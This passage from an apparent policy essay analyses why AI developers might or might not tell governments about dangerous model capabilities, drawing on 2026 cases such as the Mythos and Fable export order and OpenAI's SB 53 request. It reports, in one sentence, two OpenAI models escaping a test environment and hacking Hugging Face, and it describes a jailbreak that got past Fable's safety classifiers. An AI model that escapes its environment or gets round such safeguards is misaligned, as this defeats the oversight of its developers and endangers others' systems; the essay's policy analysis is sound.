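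A company might also tell officials in the hope of sharing responsibility for a hard decision. Some security experts and open-source developers thought Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone, so that every defender could use it. Fortune (2026) quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was most struck by how much the public depends on a few private companies that do not answer to it. His point applies even though Anthropic had briefed the government, because Anthropic still decided who got the model.

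### How much of the benefit reaches the company

Most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to people other than the developer. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a disaster costing $10 billion, and that telling the government would cut the chance to 1 percent. Telling the government would then prevent $100 million of expected damage. If the developer would bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its share of that benefit is $10 million. If telling the government also delays a release at a cost of $30 million, the developer loses $20 million overall, even though it and the public together gain $70 million.

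On these figures, help with the danger is a good reason for a government to want notice, but it isn't enough reason for a profit-seeking company to give notice. The other gains would have to make up the $20 million shortfall.

### Goodwill

Officials cannot check everything a company tells them, so they have reason to rely on its record. If a developer has volunteered bad news before, officials may believe it when it says after an accident that it has the problem under control. They may also invite it to more meetings or favor it for contracts. This goodwill is most useful to a company that expects to need it, such as one that thinks a serious accident is likely.

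Anthropic's experience suggests that briefing the government has a limited effect on a developer's relations with it. When Clark confirmed the Mythos briefing, the company was suing the Department of Defense in a case it had filed in March (Çelebi, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial published on April 24, praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and helping companies to patch their software, but still argued that the model made a clash with the White House more likely. Two months later, Capacity reported that tensions with the administration could continue.

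Anthropic kept its access to other parts of the government, including intelligence agencies, agency technology chiefs and a congressional committee. But an official who is grateful for a warning may have no influence over a colleague who is fighting the company in court, so a developer cannot count on goodwill in one part of the government to help it in another. The dispute might have been worse without the briefings, but it is hard to identify a contract or concession that Anthropic won by giving them.

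### Influence over the rules

A company that reports a danger early also supplies facts that officials need to write rules. It knows which tests exist and what a worrying result looks like, and officials with no other source may adopt its definitions.

The two leading US developers have both tried to shape federal law. In June 2026, after the release of Mythos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release. Legislators heard two well-informed companies disagree about the most important power in the law, which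 made it harder for either company to dictate the answer.

#### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI went further at the state level when it asked California on August 21, 2026, to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect the whole development process with stronger cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

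OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. It had a recent example of a gap in the law, since SB 53 had not required it to disclose that two of its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also hopes states will pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

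*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the main criticism, from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. Kimura argued that the new duties would force smaller developers to spend heavily on staff, technology and internal reviews, creating a regulatory "moat" around established companies. When OpenAI was asking for fewer state requirements in 2025, it had itself written to Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

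A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a smaller company. If monitoring costs $50 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes 0.25 percent of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 10 percent from one with sales of $500 million. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that imposed similar costs on its competitors would remove a disadvantage that OpenAI had taken on voluntarily, or give it an advantage over companies less able to pay.

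The criticism is weaker because SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers. Startups below the revenue limit would be exempt unless legislators later lowered it, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions really spare them. The law is most likely to hurt companies just above the limit and large rivals with weak monitoring. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and that both descriptions of OpenAI's request could be true.

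OpenAI's actions without the law might be better evidence of its motives, but it had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, poked fun at its account of having supported SB 53 but welcomed the request itself. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

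A developer that tells the government early can also steer the resulting rule, as the wording of OpenAI's request shows. OpenAI proposed to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Although this describes the July incident well, it does not cover a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon but has done nothing wrong in training. The amendment would therefore have left open the largest gap in the state laws.

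#### Amodei's essay of November 30

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, makes a broader proposal, with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The risk assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would bring the law closer to requiring notice before release.

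For the last principle, Amodei considered having a government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or stop them from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers training pauses, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. New legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted.

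Such a rule would affect competition differently from a fixed compliance cost. Suppose the leading developer reaches a threshold in March and a rival reaches it in June, and each needs four months to build the required safeguards. The leader has to stop first, and the rival catches up by June. But the leader resumes in July and the rival in October, so the original three-month lead returns. If the rival has neglected safety and needs eight months, it resumes the following February, and the lead grows to seven months. Amodei could fairly call that the intended incentive, though a competitor could also fairly say that the rule protects the leader from competition.

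#### Who should decide

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the question of self-interest in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that the company asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) likewise supported regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

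Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had said that Anthropic argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own benefit. This responds to people who doubt the company's sincerity, but Karpf's objection would stand even if Amodei were sincere. An honest company can still see its own tests and safeguards as the natural ones to require. Officials can reduce this problem by getting the facts from developers and advice on the thresholds from people with no stake in them.

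Some of Amodei's detailed positions do not favor Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted only cheap and predictable rules would have asked for the opposite on both points.

### Conscience and staff pressure

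Some executives would tell the government even at a loss. In the earlier example, telling the government cost the company a net $20 million and saved other people $90 million. An executive willing to spend at least 23 cents of the company's money to prevent a dollar of harm to others would still do it. An executive who cared only about profit would also do it if they expected silence to drive away researchers who would cost more than $20 million to replace.

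Amodei describes how the second motive works at Anthropic. Many recruits join because the company is known for some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so. Once a few do, Amodei writes, those employers nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would lead the rejected companies to overestimate its importance.

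This evidence is about safety practices in general. Telling the government may do less to attract recruits, because they can see a published safety policy but may never hear about a confidential briefing. Current employees are better placed to press a developer to tell the government, because they may know what the tests found.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. One criticism, listed by The AI Daily Brief, was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed responded, according to The Next Web, that only the leaders are in a position to slow down and that a company such as xAI would not do so voluntarily. This reasoning implies that conscience has more effect in a company with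 a comfortable lead than in one that is struggling to catch up.

Amodei's essay also offers some evidence that Anthropic will put itself at a disadvantage. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay hurt the company. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing when it is to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

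### If every rival also tells

A company can benefit from help with the danger even if it isn't the first to report, but it can also get much of that benefit without reporting at all. If one developer reports a new hacking ability and defenders patch the flaws it finds, a rival's similar model becomes less dangerous too. In the earlier example, the first notice cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. A second notice about the same ability might cut it only to 0.9 percent, a reduction worth $1 million to the company that sends it. Officials would still want the second notice, because they would learn how widespread the ability is and because the second model may find different flaws.

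The goodwill a developer earns by reporting depends more on what other developers do. A company stands out if it reports while its rivals stay silent, but it only meets expectations if everyone reports. Even then it has a reason to report, because officials would notice its silence. Its motive is now to avoid a penalty for secrecy rather than to earn a reward for candor, much as in the theory of unraveling.

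The first company to report has the most influence over definitions. Once five developers have described their tests, officials can compare them, and no single company's version is the obvious choice. Costly rules, by contrast, can protect all the established companies from newcomers, even if they all helped to write the rules.

An executive who tells the government out of conscience has the same reason to do so whatever rivals do, but the recruiting advantage fades as other companies copy the practice. Amodei wants them to copy it, and calls this process a "Race to the Top". Amodei says it works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

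### Warnings as advertising

Warnings can also serve as advertising, since a dangerous model is also a powerful one. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider argues, as reported by The Next Web, that OpenAI can boast that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic published a report on June 4, 2026, calling for laboratories to slow or pause frontier research, days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion.

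The November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price is not enough to establish that the essay caused the rise, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week training delay as a disaster.

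Defenders of the companies often reply by vouching for the people involved. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha does not believe that Amodei's warnings are meant to protect a market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Ojha may be right, but officials can check only whether a capability exists, not why a company told them about it. A warning that helps to sell a product may still be true. For example, the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems were real whether or not they impressed customers.

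Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the general public, which a company interested only in publicity would have been reluctant to do. The limited release probably made up for some of the lost sales, since the partners included large companies that could become customers.

The objection that disclosure is advertising applies less to a confidential notice, which customers don't see unless somebody makes it public. Advertising can even encourage disclosure by making up for some of its disadvantages to the developer, but it does this more for some capabilities than for others. A model that finds software flaws is useful to every company with software to defend, so its developer has a commercial reason to talk about it. Almost nobody can legitimately buy help with making a biological weapon, so a developer that finds this ability in its model gains much less by announcing it.

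## What does a developer fear the government will do once it knows?

Officials who learn that a model is dangerous can warn the people it threatens, but they can also delay its release, force it off the market, direct the developer's work or take ownership of the company. Executives had reason to think about both restrictions on their products and government control of their companies in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the leading laboratories were cooperating with a White House testing effort partly to avoid more draconian steps. In June the government forced one of these laboratories to withdraw its two most powerful models.

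### How Fable 5 came off the market

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff tried to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that this testing took thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. At the launch, Anthropic warned that people would probably find ways round the safeguards.

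Officials also knew the release date. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and met no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had approved the deployment. Both accounts come from the company's side.

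The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side describes a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

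Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The order rested on export-control law, which the government had never used to limit access to an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the order probably worked. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

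Rozenshtein found this legal basis plausible but was unsure that remote use of a model counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan (*The week that changed AI*, 2026) that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

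Anthropic complied but disputed the facts and objected to the process. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new frontier model. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and clear process set out in statute.

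Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the jailbreak report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders ask every day. Rozenshtein summarizes the opposite account from David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that Fable could help operate a cyber weapon, that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort.

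### Who told the government

Herrera and Nolan report that researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call that was meant to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern.

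A source told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers.

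It is less clear who started the process. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, but reported that a source had told Politico the government asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials sought a second opinion on a model they had already helped to test.

### The terms of the reversal

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

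Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the shutdown the company trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too. These are the company's own tests, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. On this evidence, the shutdown did little to protect the public.

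The government did get promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms of Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or if the company fell short. Anthropic also announced that it would give agencies early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their tests.

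The order thus led Anthropic to give more notice. It is harder to judge how it affected other companies' candor, because they saw both how much trouble an official could cause and how the official had found out.

### Did cooperation fail?

Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos in the spring, let them test Fable and told them when it would launch. None of this protected the company, and some of it may have made it a target. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Officials knew what Mythos could do largely because Anthropic had told them and the public. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could do everything in Amazon's report.

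Another disclosure had already done some damage. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account that officials approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls. But the complaint seems to have been that Anthropic told the government only after expanding the list, which is hardly a reason to tell the government less.

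Staying silent about Mythos would not have saved Fable either. Amazon found the jailbreak by using Fable, which Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos in the spring, officials would have heard about its abilities from outsiders in June and wondered what else the company was hiding. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. That may be a convenient claim to make afterwards, but if it is right, Anthropic's conduct on June 12 mattered more than anything it had or hadn't disclosed before.

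The argument that silence would have failed is convincing for a model on public sale, but not for one that only the developer can use. The unreleased model in the February example could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company could have run Amazon's test on it, so its developer could keep quiet with much less risk.

Anthropic's bad relations with the administration also make it hard to generalize from its case. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A company on better terms might expect gentler treatment, but OpenAI's experience suggests it would still face some restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit in June. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released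 GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners and delayed the full public launch, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### Direction and ownership of the company

An export order reduces a company's sales but leaves its executives in charge. Other government powers could reduce the executives' control over what the company builds and whom it serves.

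The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. The act does not transfer ownership. The government might use it to demand a model on its own terms, although it is unclear whether the act could force a developer to remove safeguards or drop its conditions of use. President Biden also relied on the act for the 2023 reporting order that Trump later revoked.

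A supply-chain designation, by contrast, shuts a company out of defense work. If the Pentagon labels a supplier a security risk, the armed forces cannot use its products, and defense contractors cannot use them in work for the Pentagon. The supplier may also lose private customers that have defense contracts. The government can threaten a company with the label to get concessions.

The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in early 2026. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Rozenshtein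 calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

That dispute was about contract terms, and no warning from Anthropic caused it. It still matters to a developer deciding whether to warn the government, because a capability that is dangerous in the wrong hands is often useful to an army. A developer that reports that its model can break into well-defended networks is also telling the Pentagon what it might ask for. If the developer wants to limit how the government uses the model, its report may start a dispute over those limits.

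#### Public stakes in AI companies

President Trump said openly on June 5 that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left. According to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*, Trump had been discussing the idea for more than a year with executives, including Altman.

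OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. A source told the newspaper that Anthropic had held no such talks.

These proposals were more about money than danger. Trump was considering a form of dividend, and one question in Washington was whether ordinary Americans would share in the companies' enormous valuations. A notice about a biological capability would add little to the case for sharing them. Semafor doubted that the stakes would ever materialize, partly because many AI companies spend their profits instead of paying them out. But its reporter thought that if Trump turned to coercion, the export controls on Anthropic could prove a stepping stone.

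#### Calls for and against nationalization

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The column opens by mocking Anthropic's proposal that regulators block any model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which Ackerman reads as permission to harm up to 50. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), opposes bailing out the owners as part of the takeover.

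Ackerman's argument depends on AI being dangerous, so every warning from a developer strengthens it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also made the comparison with weapons on June 30, according to Sobhan. He likened the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which few people think private companies should own.

Some opponents of government ownership are close to the administration. In the same week that Trump spoke in favor of government stakes, Sacks opposed them and warned against nationalization, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that every technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership, always with an appeal to safety, jobs or shared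 wealth.

A full takeover would also face a legal obstacle. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to own an AI company outright would probably need a new law. Semafor reported that Congress was largely skeptical even of a one-time tax on AI companies.

Developers thus have firm evidence that a government will restrict a product, but their only evidence that it will seize a company is talk. The Pentagon dispute falls between the two because the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms but did not take the company over.

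### The cost of telling and the cost of silence

Suppose a developer has found a dangerous capability and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government will impose a restriction if told. The restriction would cost the developer $200 million, so telling the government has an expected cost of $60 million.

If a developer stays silent, the government may still learn of the capability from someone else, as it did from Amazon. Officials would then be less forgiving than if the developer had told them. Suppose the chance of a restriction would be 60 percent, and the restriction would last twice as long and cost the developer $400 million. Being found out would then have an expected cost of $240 million. The expected cost of silence is $240 million multiplied by the chance of being found out.

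For a model on public sale, the developer might put the probability of detection at 40 percent. Silence then has an expected cost of $96 million, and telling the government is cheaper. If nobody outside the company has used the model, the probability might be 10 percent, which lowers the expected cost of silence to $24 million, so the developer keeps quiet.

| Chance of restriction after notice | Expected cost of telling | Telling is cheaper if the detection probability is above |
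|---|---|---|
| 30% | $60 million | 25% |
| 15% | $30 million | 12.5% |
| 10% | $20 million | 8.3% |

The calculation leaves out the other drawbacks and benefits of disclosure, as well as the risk of a takeover, which could outweigh everything in the table. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its spring funding round. If a notice raised the chance of an uncompensated seizure by one in 10,000, the owners' expected loss would be nearly $100 million. The 2026 debate gives little reason to think that a single notice would change the chance even that much, since the people who want public ownership already believe the technology is dangerous or lucrative enough to justify it. But an executive who thinks a notice would raise the chance that much has a strong reason to stay silent.

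### A promise that is tempting to break

A government can make it less risky for a developer to disclose a dangerous capability by promising to respond with restraint, but it has less reason to keep that promise once it has the information.

Suppose 100 developers have each found a capability in an unreleased model, with the costs above and a 10 percent chance of detection. No developer knows how seriously officials will take its case. Ten of the capabilities are so dangerous that officials would restrict the model under any sensible rule. Another 20 are borderline. Restricting a model with one of these would prevent $50 million of expected harm and cost the country $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. The other 70 need no restriction.

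If officials restrict a model whenever it seems worthwhile, they restrict 30 of the 100 models. Each developer therefore expects a 30 percent chance of restriction and stays silent. If officials promise to leave the borderline models alone, and the developers believe them, the chance falls to 10 percent. Reporting then costs a developer $20 million, compared with $24 million for staying silent, so all 100 developers report.

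Suppose each report is worth $40 million to the public because defenders can prepare. A promise not to restrict the twenty borderline models brings in reports worth $4 billion and costs the $400 million that officials could have gained by restricting them, so it is worth making. Once the reports are in, however, the government could break its promise and gain the $400 million as well. Developers can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and stay silent, and the government loses nearly all of the $4 billion. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off if the government could bind itself to keep the promise.

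A government that expects new reports every year has some reason to keep its word, because breaking it this year could cost $4 billion next year. But the official making the decision may not see it that way. After an alarming phone call, that official knows that people will blame them for doing nothing if a disaster follows, but not for reports that companies never send in later years.

In the June letter that let Mythos 5 return, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the government did approve Fable before the launch, that approval lasted three days.

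This is defensible, because Amazon's report was new information, and no responsible official can promise to ignore new information about a weapon. A promise never to restrict a model would be unbelievable and unwise. But a government can promise to act only on certain grounds and by a certain procedure, and in June a developer could not look up either one.

Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick about these issues on June 18. They asked which tests the order was based on and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Other questions covered what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the official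 in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one.

### Learning without restricting

A government can make a promise of restraint believable by giving the job of learning about models to a body that cannot restrict them. OpenAI's federal proposal would have CAISI evaluate models but give it no veto over their release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but the developer could release the model after a deadline even if CAISI had not finished. Developers would then have less reason to fear the evaluation or hide things from the evaluators.

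The plan's weakness is that the rest of the government keeps its powers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary signed the order against Fable. Unless the law also limited what other officials could do with CAISI's results, those officials could restrict a model the day after reading them. For developers to trust the separation, it would have to restrict how the findings are shared. For example, the evaluator might keep its findings from the export-control office unless a model exceeded a published danger level.

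The Institute for Security and Technology also objects that such an evaluation may not accomplish much. The requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to test their models in time. If CAISI falls behind, developers release their models anyway. OpenAI's proposal would back up the evaluation by keeping companies liable for severe harm, but it states this as a principle and leaves legislators to write the standard.

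Officials who cannot stop a release can still use advance notice of a hacking model to help defenders patch their systems before it comes out. Notice of a biological capability may be less useful, because there may be nothing to patch. If a company tells officials on Monday that its model can guide a novice to a biological weapon and releases it on Friday, they can do almost nothing with the information.

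Officials without a veto can still ask a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. It did so two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to take down its models, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the lesson for companies was not to "screw with the White House". A request probably works better when developers know what may follow a refusal, so an evaluator with no veto may owe much of its influence to the powers that developers fear.

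Anthropic's proposal would keep the government's veto over releases but limit officials' discretion in using it. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wanted any veto to depend on an outside assessment of the risks, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In the example with 100 developers, such a law would let officials restrict the ten most dangerous models but not the twenty borderline ones. Developers would not have to trust officials to restrain themselves, because a court could enforce the limit.

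Any such law needs a way to tell a severe case from a borderline one. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because older models could do the same things. A government that had agreed to the scale beforehand would have found it harder to justify the order. But the scale would apply to the drafting companies' own products, so officials have reason to check what those companies count as severe.

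Even a perfectly kept promise won't reassure every developer, because some will know that their model is among the ten most dangerous. If they tell the government, they are certain to be restricted, which costs them the full $200 million. If discovery would also make the longer, $400 million restriction certain, then with a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is only $40 million. These developers would tell only if they thought the government had at least an even chance of finding out by itself.

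## What could rivals and investors learn from a notice?

Even a developer that expects officials to show restraint may worry about who else will read its notice. Verrecchia's disclosure cost includes harm from competitors, who could learn from a full notice that a capability is possible, roughly when the developer reached it and how the developer measured it.

### Why the bare fact helps a rival

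Developers spend heavily on training methods that may not work. Suppose a rival could spend $400 million on a method it thinks has a 30 percent chance of producing a model worth $1 billion. The expected return is $300 million, so it doesn't try. Then it hears that the leading company has reached the capability, probably by a similar method, and raises its estimate to 70 percent. The expected return is now $700 million, so the rival starts work without having been told how the leader did it.

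A rival may want a dangerous capability because the same skills have legitimate uses. A model that can break into networks is probably also good at writing software, and one that can correct errors in a pathogen experiment may be useful to a drug company.

A rival can use the date in a notice to work out how far behind it is, and may respond by moving staff, buying more computing power or cutting its own testing short. A description of the tests saves the rival the work of designing them and gives it a target to train towards.

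How much a leaked notice helps a rival depends on when the rival would have learned the same information anyway. A notice sent two weeks before a public launch gives away very little. If the developer plans to keep the model in-house for six months, a leak could eliminate much of its lead.

### How a notice could get out

Competitors and journalists can ask American government agencies for their records. California has exempted the reports that SB 53 creates from its public-records act. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the exemption covers incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees whom the law protects. It does not cover a voluntary letter about a capability that has harmed nobody. The sender would have to rely on more general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, and the state or a court might not agree that they applied. The sender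 could make a similar argument under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

California's emergency office and attorney general may also send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still send the report after doing so. The section on reporting does not require them to ask the developer first or to attach conditions to what they send. California exempts the reports only from its own records act, so federal law governs the disclosure of copies held by federal agencies.

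Each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If an agency shares a notice with four others, and each of the five has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent.

Summaries of internal-use risk get more protection. The emergency office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on passing reports along does not mention these summaries. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of incidents that combines the details and removes the names. Because there are so few frontier developers, a competitor may still be able to guess which one had an incident.

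Rivals can learn some of what notices contain by hiring the officials who read them. AI companies want people with the skills to understand a notice. An official who has read notices from five developers knows which capabilities each has reached and which tests they trust. Confidentiality rules can stop a former official from handing over documents, but it is much harder to stop them from steering a new employer away from an approach they know has failed.

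Spies are a different problem because they may want to use the capability as a weapon. An agency that holds notices from every developer is a more attractive target than a company that holds only its own, and a thief could learn from even a short notice whose model weights to steal. Governments do lose secrets. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people.

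#### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

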